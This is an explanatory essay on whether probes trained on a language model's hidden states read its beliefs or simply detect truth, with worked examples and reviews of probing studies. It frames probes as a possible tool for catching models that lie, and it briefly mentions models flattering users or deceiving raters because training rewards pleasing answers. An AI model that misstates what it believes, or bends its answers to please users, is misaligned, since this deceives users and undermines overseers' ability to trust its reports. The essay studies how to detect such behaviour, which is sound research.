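# Whether a probe more accurate than a language model's own answers can be reading its beliefs

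## Probes, answers and the thought experiment

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. To find out whether a model treats a statement as true, researchers can ask it. They can also record the numbers the network computes while it processes the statement, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether the statement is true. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on the same questions, as a few groups had done before, and found that the probes were more accurate than the answers.

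A probe can be right where the model's answers are wrong for reasons that have little to do with the model's beliefs, so its higher accuracy alone does not show that it has found what the model really believes. People who hope to catch a model lying would like the probe to be reading beliefs, since a lie is a gap between belief and statement.

### From a text to an answer

The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe two operations in each layer. A mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each token's list separately. A token's list after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer, and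 it usually contains thousands of numbers.

Their example is the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model predicts the next token from the final hidden state of the last token alone, so whatever bears on the prediction has to reach the position of the word "in" by the top layer. From that state the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the logit. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum over the whole vocabulary gives probabilities:

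p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_i is the logit of token i. "Louisiana" should get a high probability here and "banana" a low one. To write a longer text, the program picks a probable token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

### How researchers train and test a probe

The usual probe is a logistic regression. It takes a hidden state h and returns a number between 0 and 1,

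p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the output is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The language model itself does not change. The labels come from outside it, from a person or a dataset that already has the facts.

*LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical way to train a probe. For each question, the experimenters take one correct and one incorrect answer, using an incorrect answer from the model's own output when possible. They run the question and answer through the model, save the hidden state of the last token at every layer, and fit a separate logistic regression to each layer. They keep the layer that does best on a development set and report its scores on a test set. Another kind of probe just takes the difference between the average hidden state of true statements and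 that of false ones. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe, training on 80% of the statements and testing on the rest. Logistic regression and another linear method did best, and accuracy peaked in the middle layers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, that classified 94% of clear-cut test statements correctly.

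The probe is not given the statement. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the probe to someone who has only a brain scan of a person considering a claim and must say whether the person believes it.

How much the test can be trusted depends on what the experimenters held out of training. If the test statements are built like the training ones, a probe can pass by using some feature that happens to go along with truth in both. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an example from their earlier work with probes that other researchers had trained on sentences without negations. When they added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Stricter designs hold out whole types of item. Another check is to train a classifier on the wording alone and see how closely it matches the probe's score. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) did this for one well-known set of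 truth probes and found that they generalized to new statement types substantially better than the wording classifier did. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how general such probes are. In the earlier work that *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reviews, probes did well on simple logical variants of their training statements and less well on broad question sets.

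### What counts as the model's own answer

Researchers can collect a model's own answers in several ways. The simplest is to let the model write freely and grade the text. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) regard a single written answer as weak evidence of what a model knows, because the answer can change with the phrasing of the question or the rule for picking tokens. Picking one token at a time can even produce a wrong answer when the model gives a correct one a higher probability.

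In forced choice, the experimenter compares only the logits of two answer words, say YES and NO, and takes the higher one as the model's answer. The difference between the two logits is the margin, and the answer flips when the margin crosses a threshold, which is zero unless someone moves it. The experimenter can also use the margin itself as the measurement, since margins of 8 and 0.1 both give YES but differ greatly in strength. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues introduced a different measure, P(True). They showed a model a question with a proposed answer, often one the model had produced itself, and recorded the probability it gave to the answer being true.

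The method used to get a model's answers can change its measured accuracy considerably. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave models the premises of a logical argument and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. A model with 8 billion parameters was right 84.8% of the time in free text and 94.3% under forced choice. Of its 1,200 free-text replies, 113 contained neither YES nor NO.

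Accuracy is the share of statements for which the model's answer, or the probe's classification, is correct. If half the statements are true, guessing gives 50%. AUC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

A toy example shows how much accuracy and AUC can differ. Three true statements have margins of 5, 4 and 2, and three false ones have margins of 3, 1 and 0.5. All six margins are above zero, so the model answers YES every time and scores 50%. Yet the true statement has the higher margin in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.89. With a threshold of 1.5, the model would have answered five of the six correctly.

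Villuri and colleagues found a real model in nearly this position. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES on all 1,200 trials. Half of the trials called for NO, so its accuracy was exactly 50%, but its margin had an AUC of 0.887. A probe on its hidden states reached an accuracy of 89.8% and an AUC of 0.964. The surplus, meaning the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of the answers, was almost 40 points, while the probe's AUC was less than 0.08 higher than the margin's.

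*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that when a probe scores answers to many different questions together, it can get a high AUC just by detecting which questions are hard.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains that predictions made with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time on average. Calibration is separate from ranking, which AUC measures. Halving every probability a well-calibrated model gives ruins its calibration but leaves its AUC unchanged. Conversely, a model that gives 50% to every statement in a balanced set is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank the statements.

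### A working notion of belief

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than everyday speech does. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), it covers anything a person takes to be the case, even that there is a coffee mug on the desk. Beliefs guide action, so someone who wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge walks to the fridge. Beliefs also tend to track the truth, because people mostly form them in response to evidence, but they can be false.

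*Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini's (2025) entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes an experimental design that relies on this last feature. Researchers give some smokers ordinary cigarettes and others cigarettes without nicotine, then tell half of each group that their cigarettes contain nicotine and the other half that they don't. If all the smokers believe what they are told, half of them are mistaken, so an instrument that read their beliefs without error would be wrong about the nicotine half the time. A chemical test of the cigarettes would always be right about the nicotine but would not show what anyone believed. In the study the entry cites, believing that one was getting nicotine relieved cravings more than getting it did.

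Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein hold that a state in a model counts as a belief only if it helps guide the output and is reasonably accurate on matters where one would expect the model to be right. On other matters, a belief can be false. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the first condition. They asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases, for example whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, and checked whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the responses, could predict the rest. For the most capable models, it ranked the held-out responses correctly 80% to 95% of the time; for weaker models it did much worse. So treating strong models as having beliefs helps predict what they do, at least on decisions like these. However, Smolin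 and Wilder inferred their number from outputs and did not look for it in the hidden states, where a probe would have to find it.

A language model's belief is a state that represents something as true, helps guide what the model does, and can be false. An instrument is a belief-reader if its output matches these states, including the false ones, and a truth detector if its output matches the facts, whatever the model believes.

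### The thought experiment

Suppose a language model judges 70% of a large set of true-or-false statements correctly, and a probe trained on its hidden states gets 75% on statements it was not trained on. Casper (2023) used these figures in *Cognitive Dissonance*, a talk on the study of the same name, to illustrate a common finding.

The probe's 75% accuracy, five points above that of the model's answers, may mean that on about 5% of the statements the model represents the truth internally but says something false. Casper questioned that interpretation. The gap is small and could have more ordinary causes. The probe may have done better because it was trained on many labelled examples while the model answered without any, or because the answer format suited the model poorly. Gaps in real data vary widely. For GPT-J, an older model, Liu and colleagues measured accuracies of 84.1% for the answers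 and 88.6% for the probe on science exam questions, 61.8% and 62.5% on general yes-or-no questions, and 50.4% and 71.0% on a set of crowdsourced factual claims.

Now suppose a better probe reaches 85%, which halves the errors. The same candidate explanations remain, but each must account for a larger gap. A forced-choice answer depends only on the margin, and the margin depends only on the final hidden state, so the answer cannot carry more information about the truth than the state does, and it will generally carry less. The lost information may include a verdict the model had reached, but it may also include raw material, such as names, topic and word associations, from which a probe with enough labelled examples could derive a verdict the model never reached.

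The probe then scores 100%, so it is right even about the 30% of statements that the model gets wrong. If it is reading beliefs, the model has no false beliefs about any statement in the set, and each of its wrong answers fails to express what it believes. If the model does have false beliefs about some of the statements, the probe differs from the model's beliefs on exactly those statements.

### A thousand statements

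The middle stage is worth working out in numbers. Of 1,000 statements, the model's answers are right on 700 and the probe on 850. One way for the two to overlap is this:

| | Probe right | Probe wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 620 | 80 | 700 |
| Answers wrong | 230 | 70 | 300 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The probe is right on 230 of the 300 statements the model got wrong, and wrong on 80 of the 700 the model got right. It therefore gets 150 more statements right than the model does, a lead of 15 percentage points. The two disagree on 310 statements, more than twice the size of that lead. Since every statement is either true or false, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, and the probe is right in 74% of them.

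The two accuracies do not determine this table. With the model's answers right on 700 statements and the probe right on 850, the two could disagree on as few as 150 statements (if the probe is right wherever the answers are) or as many as 450 (if they are never wrong together). If their errors were independent, both would be right on 595 statements and they would disagree on 360. The accuracies would determine the table if the probe were 100% accurate, because it would then disagree with the answers on exactly the 300 statements the model gets wrong.

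Any account of the probe has to explain the 80 statements where the answer was right and the probe was wrong, as well as the 230 where the probe was right and the answer was wrong. If the probe reads the model's beliefs, then on each of the 80, either the model believed something false and still gave the right answer, or the probe misread the model's belief. Liu and colleagues found that on two of their three datasets, the answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse.

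Four explanations, alone or together, could account for the probe's extra accuracy. The probe may read knowledge that the model holds but does not express. It may make the judgement itself, using information in the model that the model never used to form a judgement. The experimenter may have read the answers off the model badly, making them seem less accurate than they are. Or the probe, especially if it is nearly perfect, may detect what is true rather than what the model believes.

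## The view that the probe reads knowledge the model does not express

On this view, the model in the 1,000-statement example already had the right verdict on most of the 230 statements that only the probe got right, but did not give it in its answers.

### Why a model might know more than it says

People often know things they fail to say. Listeners don't conclude from a slip of the tongue that the speaker doesn't know the word. Gekhman and colleagues mention the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person can't recall a word they know. People also understand words that they can't retrieve when they speak. In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the speaker's use of it.

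Training can also lead language models to say things that differ from what they know. In their survey of honesty, Li and colleagues distinguish self-knowledge, a model's ability to recognize what it knows, from self-expression, its ability to convey that knowledge faithfully. They count changing an answer to suit the user's views as a failure of self-expression. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, point out that a model trained on human or AI ratings is trained to please the rater, and that some form of deception might do this best. Even without ratings, a model learns to predict likely text, which is not always true. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, suggest that mechanisms favouring likely text may override those favouring true text.

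Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, give three more mechanical reasons. First, a model cannot take back a token it has written. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings remain, and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 ended the sentence with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. Second, a true claim may have many wordings that split its probability. If ten true wordings have a probability of 6% each and one false wording has 10%, the false one is the most likely sentence, although the true ones add up to 60%. Third, programs often pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so a false continuation sometimes comes up by chance.

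Azaria and Mitchell also argue that a model needs some internal notion of truth to predict text well. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a writer is likely to add that this is a misconception from the past, and after "The Earth orbits the sun", to go on to the other planets. This is a good reason to expect a model to represent well-known misconceptions as false, but a weaker reason to expect it to represent whether obscure claims are true, because the text that follows a false obscure claim looks much like the text that follows a true one.

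### Early evidence

Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 short statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. They made most of the false ones by swapping in a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained their probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers, on five topics and tested it on the sixth. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), a later test of the method, this design was meant to make the probe independent of any topic.

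The probe averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7b, an open model from Facebook. The model itself reached 54% when it was given three or five labelled examples and asked to judge a statement. That 54% includes an adjustment in the model's favour. Because the model leaned towards "true", Azaria and Mitchell counted an answer as "true" only if the ratio of the probability of "true" to that of "false" was above average. The probe reached 83% on Llama 2 7B, but Azaria and Mitchell did not measure the accuracy of that model's own answers, so this result doesn't show whether the probe was more accurate than the model.

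Two controls make it unlikely that the probe relied on wording or memorization alone. The same classifier, trained on the representations of BERT, an older and smaller language model, reached only 54% accuracy. When the true and false labels were shuffled, accuracy on the training data fell from 86.4% to 62.5%, so the classifier could not simply memorize its examples. It had found some regularity in OPT's hidden states that correlated with truth.

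The probe was less accurate on sentences that OPT had written itself, which are the ones that matter for the claim in the paper's title. On 245 such sentences, the probe on the best layer was 64% accurate, or 71% with the threshold set on a separate 30% of them. The model's own judgements were at chance.

Researchers still use the method. *LUMOS* applies a version of it to multiple-choice questions, scoring every option and taking the highest as a measure of the facts stored in the model. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reran the original probe on altered versions of its test statements, using the layer that had worked best on the unaltered ones. It concludes in its subtitle that "Truthfulness Representations Rely on Superficial Resemblance". If so, the probe's success on a new topic depends partly on the new statements looking like familiar ones, which fits Herrmann and Levinstein's finding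 that the probe fails on negated sentences.

Li, Patel and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to catch common misconceptions. They paired each question with listed true and false answers, which gave 5,918 pairs, and trained a separate linear probe on each of LLaMA-7B's attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel within a layer. Many probes were no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. When the model wrote its own answers, 31.6% were true. The paper reports a 40% difference between probe accuracy and generation accuracy, although these two figures differ by 51.7 percentage points.

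The gap compares two different tasks. The probe sorts a supplied answer into true or false, so guessing would get about half right, but the model has to write its own answer, where guessing would rarely succeed. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, later gave probe and model the same multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. The probe was more accurate than the model by 21.3 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 19.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. These models are newer, so the results can't exactly correct the earlier figure, but the mismatch between tasks probably accounted for a large part of the 40%.

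The second half of the 2023 study is better evidence. The researchers chose the heads with the most accurate probes and, while the model was writing, shifted each head's output in the direction that separated true answers from false ones. For the score, they multiplied the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model could not score well by always declining to comment. For Alpaca, a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, the score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. For plain LLaMA-7B, it rose from 30.5% to 42.3% with the best direction and only to 31.2% with a random one.

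The shift is the same for every question, so it cannot supply the answer to any particular one, and whatever made the new answers true had to come from the model. This is real evidence for hidden knowledge. But a fixed shift towards caution could also help on a benchmark made of popular myths, and the model did reply "I have no comment" more often as the shift grew stronger. Its accuracy in choosing among listed answers rose only from 25.7% to 28.8%. When the same directions were applied without adjustment to three other question sets, accuracy rose by 1.5 to 4.7 points. Showing the model some example questions and answers beforehand worked better on TruthfulQA than the shift, scoring 49.5% against 43.5% in a comparison using equal amounts of data.

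### Reading the model's own answers

Orgad and colleagues tested whether a probe could tell when a model's written answer was wrong, using four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and ten datasets, including trivia, arithmetic and film reviews. Earlier work had mostly probed the last token of the answer. They probed the token that carries the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", which worked much better. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the probe's AUC rose from 0.71 at the last token to 0.85 at the answer. The best logit-based measure reached 0.75, and P(True) reached 0.74 at best.

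They then tried each probe on the other nine datasets. Most of the AUCs were above 0.5, which could suggest a general signal of truth, but the probes did little better than the logits alone. They carried over between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions or different tests of common sense, but rarely to other tasks. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truth and that earlier evidence for a universal one "may therefore have been overstated". This is a difficulty for the view that probes read what a model believes, because a belief about a capital city and a belief about a sum ought to have something in common as beliefs, and a probe that had found it should work on both. A defender of the view can answer that the model stores its verdicts in different forms for different subjects, but would then need separate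 evidence for each probe that it has found a verdict.

In their last experiment, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose among them. Accuracy improved on all three tasks. The gains reached 30 to 40 points in some of the groups of questions where the model mostly gave a wrong answer or wavered, and were minimal where it was mostly right. But the groups were defined by how often the model was right. Where it usually gave the same wrong answer, choosing its usual answer was bound to score badly, and almost any other method would do better. The overall improvement is therefore more reliable evidence that the probe could identify right answers the model gave only occasionally.

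### Knowledge as ranking: *Inside-Out*

Gekhman and colleagues built on this experiment, and theirs is the most careful case for hidden knowledge. They start with a definition. A model knows a fact to the extent that some way of scoring answers places the right ones above the wrong ones. For a question q, take every pair made of a correct answer a and a plausible but incorrect answer a′. Then

K(q) = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, a′)) / (number of pairs)

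where S is the scoring method. In full, K averages this over all the ways of phrasing the question, but the study used one phrasing each to save computation. K* is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise, so the average K* is the share of facts that the method ranks perfectly. K is much like an AUC computed separately for each question.

The scoring method S can be external or internal. An external method uses only the probabilities the model gives to tokens. The study tested three: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). Its internal method was a logistic-regression probe on the hidden state of the question and answer together. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal method gives a higher average K than every external one and the difference is statistically significant. The definition covers all possible external methods,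 but a study can test only some of them, and unlike the probe, none of these three was trained on labelled answers.

The questions came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked who someone's spouse is, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. The researchers chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and each question has only one right answer. They tested about 1,700 questions on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each question, they generated one answer by taking the model's most likely token at each step, then sampled 1,000 more. Another language model compared every answer with the one in the database, and it agreed with human graders more than 99% of the time. In 64% of questions, the sample did not include the database's answer, so the researchers added it.

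The probe gave a higher K than the best external method for all three models and all four relations. Its K was 40% higher on average, 57% higher for Gemma and only 14% higher for Llama. P(True) was the best external method in every case, and for Llama it came close to the probe, so Llama could still confirm, when asked, much of what it failed to write.

The most surprising cases are those where the model never wrote a right answer. In 56% of questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. According to the paper's introduction, in 9% of questions the probe scored the added right answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never produced it. A later count requires that no sample was correct, that the model gave the database's answer a probability below 1%, and that the ranking was perfect. These stricter conditions held for 7.2% of questions. Luck is not a plausible explanation, because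 a random ranking would very rarely put the right answer above so many wrong ones. For the questions about spouses alone, the grading model marked some 311,000 answers as wrong across the three models, or more than a hundred per question.

One example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", put to Gemma. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. The scores were:

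| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Ranking the answers by Gemma's probability of writing them puts only three pairs in the right order, because Gemma strongly favours "BMW". P(True) orders five pairs correctly and ties "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group". The probe orders all eight correctly, so K* is 1. In 1,000 attempts, Gemma wrote "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses".

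The example also shows that a probe can get a perfect K* while giving every answer a low probability of being correct. It gave "Volvo" 0.080 and "BMW Group" 0.065, and at the usual threshold of 0.5 it would have classified all six answers as false. A ranking shows which answer the score favours, but does not by itself show that the model believes that answer. A simple preference for answers that repeat a word from the question would also have put the two Volvo answers on top, so the example is better as an illustration of the idea than as evidence for it.

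The gap looks smaller when the probe is used to choose answers. Taking the model's most likely answer gave 21.2% accuracy on average, and letting the probe choose from the 1,000 sampled answers gave 23.7%, a gain of only 2.5 points, or 12% in relative terms. When the database's answer was added to the list, the probe chose correctly 32.0% of the time. Perfect choices from the sampled answers alone would have given 44.3%, so the probe often missed a correct answer that the model had sampled. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained least from the probe's choices, just one point. A large gap in K therefore doesn't mean that the model has many usable answers it doesn't give.

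### Where the surplus is large and where it vanishes

Park and colleagues looked for knowledge the model does not express across eleven multiple-choice benchmarks. At each layer they trained two linear probes on the same hidden state, a knowledge probe to predict the correct option and a prediction probe to predict the option the model would choose. If the model's choices followed its knowledge, the two probes should give much the same result.

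On most tests of factual knowledge, the knowledge probe was about as accurate as the model's own answers. It was within 0.6 points of the model on school science questions, medical research questions and most of the academic subjects in MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, and 2 to 4 points ahead on the humanities questions. On tests of reasoning it led by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Its largest leads were on TruthfulQA and on BBQ, a test of social bias. On BBQ's questions about age, it was 29.3 points ahead for Llama.

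If the surplus is stored knowledge, it is odd that it almost disappears on the benchmarks that test stored knowledge most directly. It is large on BBQ and TruthfulQA, where the correct answers follow patterns that a probe can learn. About half of the BBQ questions don't give enough information, so the right choice is "undetermined". Llama chose that option in only 13% to 27% of cases, while the knowledge probe chose it in 38% to 51%. Park and colleagues think that the model has the right answer but is too ready to give a definite one. But a probe trained on BBQ's answer key also learns that "undetermined" is right about half the time, which the model was not taught. On TruthfulQA, the popular belief tends to be wrong. So some of the surplus may come from the probe learning these patterns.

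The results do not contradict those of Gekhman and colleagues, who used rarer facts and ranked long lists of answers. On a four-option exam question, a model that can recognize the right option can usually also select it, so its recognition has less room to be more accurate than its answers.

Park and colleagues then tried to align the two signals. They treat each probe's weights as defining a small subspace of the hidden state, and a state's scores on the probe as its coordinates there. The average angle between the two subspaces was 60 to 80 degrees in the middle layers and close to 90 in the later layers, about what one would expect of two random subspaces. Their method, KAPPA, changes the hidden state while the model is answering so that its prediction coordinates match its knowledge coordinates, while changing other directions as little as possible. They report that it narrows the gap,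 improves accuracy more than existing methods of this type, and partly carries over to similar tasks and to free writing.

KAPPA is useful for improving answers, but it is weak evidence that the model already knew them. It writes the probe's prediction for each question into the part of the model's internal state that controls its choice. This would raise accuracy in the same way if the probe had computed the prediction itself, as long as its predictions were usually right. The fixed shift that Li, Patel and colleagues used provides better evidence, because it contains no information about the particular question. Neither method shows whether the model uses the signal when nobody intervenes.

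### What a high score might mean instead

A probe can be right about an answer by detecting that the model is unsure. Suppose a model has no idea who wrote a certain novel. If its hidden state reflects that uncertainty, a probe that classifies its answer as wrong will usually be correct, even without any information about who wrote the novel. Gekhman and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work, noting that someone can know an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

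The data of Orgad and colleagues suggest that a fair part of what their probes detect is how likely the model is to answer a question correctly. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a probe that read the end of the question, before the model had written anything, predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUC of 0.76. It had no answer to assess, so it must have been tracking how likely the model was to get the question right. The AUC rose to 0.85 at the answer itself, and only this increase could reflect an assessment of that answer. Other probes, trained to recognize kinds of error, easily identified questions to which the model gave many different answers, with AUCs between 0.84 and 0.90, but did much worse, between 0.59 and 0.67, on questions where it kept giving the same wrong one. Hidden knowledge would be most interesting in these consistent errors, but a false belief is the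 obvious alternative explanation for them.

Ranking the answers to one question deals with most of this objection, because the question is equally hard for every candidate and sensing its difficulty cannot help to order them. This is the main reason to give Gekhman and colleagues' result more weight than the earlier ones. A smaller piece of evidence is that Liu and colleagues sometimes raised accuracy further by combining their probes with the models' answers. If the probe were only a cleaner version of the answer, combining them should not help much.

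Recognizing an answer is also different from having it. The model computed the hidden state that the probe reads for "Volvo Buses" with "Volvo Buses" already in its input. Similarly, a woman who cannot say who wrote a book may pick the right name from a list of ten. She has learned something about the book, but it would be odd to say that, before she saw the list, she believed this person wrote it. She may have formed that judgement only when she saw the name. So the 7.2% of cases where the right answer never appeared show that the probe could recognize an answer from the model's state. They don't show that the model already held the answer and could not express it, which the comparison with the tip of the tongue assumes.

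This objection weakens the argument about true-or-false statements less, because the model and the probe are both given the statement and only have to recognize whether it is true. The probe has to be more accurate than the model's own verdict on that statement, which P(True) measures. The average gap of 40% is a gap over P(True), so the objection does not remove it. If a model is shown a statement, judges it true and then calls it false, it does not matter whether it could have produced the statement itself.

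The last difficulty is that people train these probes using the correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues give two replies, the first about the choice of training examples. Azaria and Mitchell, and Li, Patel and colleagues, trained on right and wrong answers that did not come from the model. The model often finds such wrong answers unlikely, so the probe may learn to detect likelihood instead of truth. Orgad and colleagues trained on the model's own right and wrong answers. The right ones tend to come from questions the model can answer and the wrong ones from questions it can't, so the probe may learn to detect whether the model knows the subject. Gekhman and colleagues instead used only questions the model had answered correctly. For each question, they took the model's correct answer as the true example and sampled with more randomness until they got a false one, a method they call knowledge-aware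 probing. They did not test whether the risks they describe are real, or how much their method helps.

Their other reply is that no fact in the test appeared in training. They removed questions that occurred in both sets and, for marriages, made sure that a person in one set was not the answer in the other. The probe was trained on 2,000 questions and did about as well with half as many. It could not have learned from its labels who is married to whom in the test, but it might have learned something about form. The true training examples matched the database's wording exactly, as did the answers they added to the test, while the wrong candidates were whatever the model wrote.

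If that effect is small, the facts must come from the model. A probe cannot rank an unfamiliar bus manufacturer above BMW unless the hidden state contains something that connects the bus with its maker. But the hidden state may contain that connection without containing a judgment about which answer is correct, and 2,000 labelled examples may be enough to teach a probe to make that judgment itself.

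## The view that the probe makes the judgement itself

Training a probe on labels rewards it for being right about the facts, while training a language model rewards it for likely text and pleasing answers. A probe will therefore use anything in the hidden state that correlates with the labels, whether or not the model treats it as a sign of truth. On this view, the probe itself made most of the 230 judgements that only it got right in the 1,000-statement example.

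### The uncle and the nine cues

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, their earlier paper testing probes on negated sentences, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) compare the probe to a forecaster who earns money for accurate stock predictions. The forecaster knows nothing about stocks and relies entirely on his uncle, whose tips are always wrong, so he reverses every tip. His forecasts are always right and depend only on the uncle's advice, but they are the opposite of what the uncle believes.

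The uncle does not believe the reversed forecasts, though someone who saw that they are 100 points more accurate than his own might conclude that he secretly understands the market. The reversed forecasts do carry information about prices, since nobody is wrong every time by luck, but he never uses them. He buys stocks on his own forecasts and loses money. A belief has to help guide what its holder does, a condition that Levinstein and Herrmann adapt from a 2023 paper by Harding. Harding also requires that a representation be able to misrepresent, which matters most for near-perfect probes.

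The uncle at least has an opinion about every stock. A model may have no opinion at all. Suppose its hidden state contains nine independent cues to whether a statement is true, such as how often the two names in it occur together, or how much its wording resembles that of an encyclopedia. Each cue points the right way 65% of the time, for true and false statements alike. The model's answer follows one of the cues, so it is right 65% of the time. A researcher now fits a logistic regression to the nine cues. Since they are equally reliable, it learns equal weights and takes a majority vote, which is right whenever at least five cues are:

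Σ (k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) · 0.65^k · 0.35^(9−k) ≈ 0.83

The probe is 18 points more accurate than the model's own answers, although no state in the model is a judgement about whether the statement is true. The probe makes that judgement itself by combining separate pieces of evidence that the model had not combined.

Over 1,000 statements, the probe and the answers would both be right on about 581, only the probe on 247, only the answers on 69, and neither on 103. These numbers are close to those in the earlier table, where the awkward group was the 80 statements that only the answers got right. The corresponding 69 here are easy to explain, because the cue behind the answer was right and most of the other cues were wrong.

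The probe in this example is also perfectly calibrated. A five-to-four vote gives a probability of 65% and a unanimous vote gives 99.6%, and votes of each kind are right that often. Good calibration is therefore not evidence that a probe has found the model's own degree of confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann make the same point more generally, noting that the probe, unlike the model, is penalized for inaccurate probabilities.

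Real cues overlap, and nine cues that always agreed would be no more informative than one, but a hidden state has thousands of numbers and can hold many weak cues. The harder objection is that a model would surely combine the cues itself if doing so improved its predictions. However, working out whether obscure claims are true improves a model's predictions much less than working out whether common misconceptions are true. The view that the probe makes the judgement itself is therefore most plausible for obscure claims.

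### How much a limited decoder can extract

One might hope to settle the matter by measuring how much information about truth the hidden state contains. The standard measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the state R reduces uncertainty about a property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed why this fails. The network computes its hidden states from the text by a fixed procedure, and processing data can never add information in this sense. The states therefore contain no more information about T than the text does. For BERT they proved that the two amounts are equal, on the mild assumption that no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors.

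Pimentel and colleagues wrote about grammar, but their argument applies equally to truth. A chemist needs only the sentence "The atomic number of hydrogen is 34" to know that it is false. By this measure, the text has all the information there is, and so does any network that preserves the text. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that there is "no difference" between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding it, and that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train. That would remove the distinction between reading a judgement and making one. But they also recognised that a perfect probe would teach researchers about language and nothing about the network, so they asked for a definition of how easy information is to extract.

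Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply one. They fix a set V of decoders that an observer may use, for example all logistic regressions, and define the uncertainty that remains for the best decoder in the set:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y)

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that decoder f gives to the correct label y after seeing x. The difference, I_V, is the V-information, or usable information. If V contains every possible decoder, V-information equals mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted coded messages that in principle contain the enemy's plans, but tell a reader who cannot break the code almost nothing. Decrypting the messages increases their usable information about the plans, but cannot increase their mutual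 information with them.

In the nine-cue example, half the statements are true, so each statement's truth value carries one bit of information. A decoder restricted to the cue the model relies on most recovers 0.07 bits, while a logistic regression on all nine cues recovers 0.44. The state is the same in both measurements, and only the set of decoders differs.

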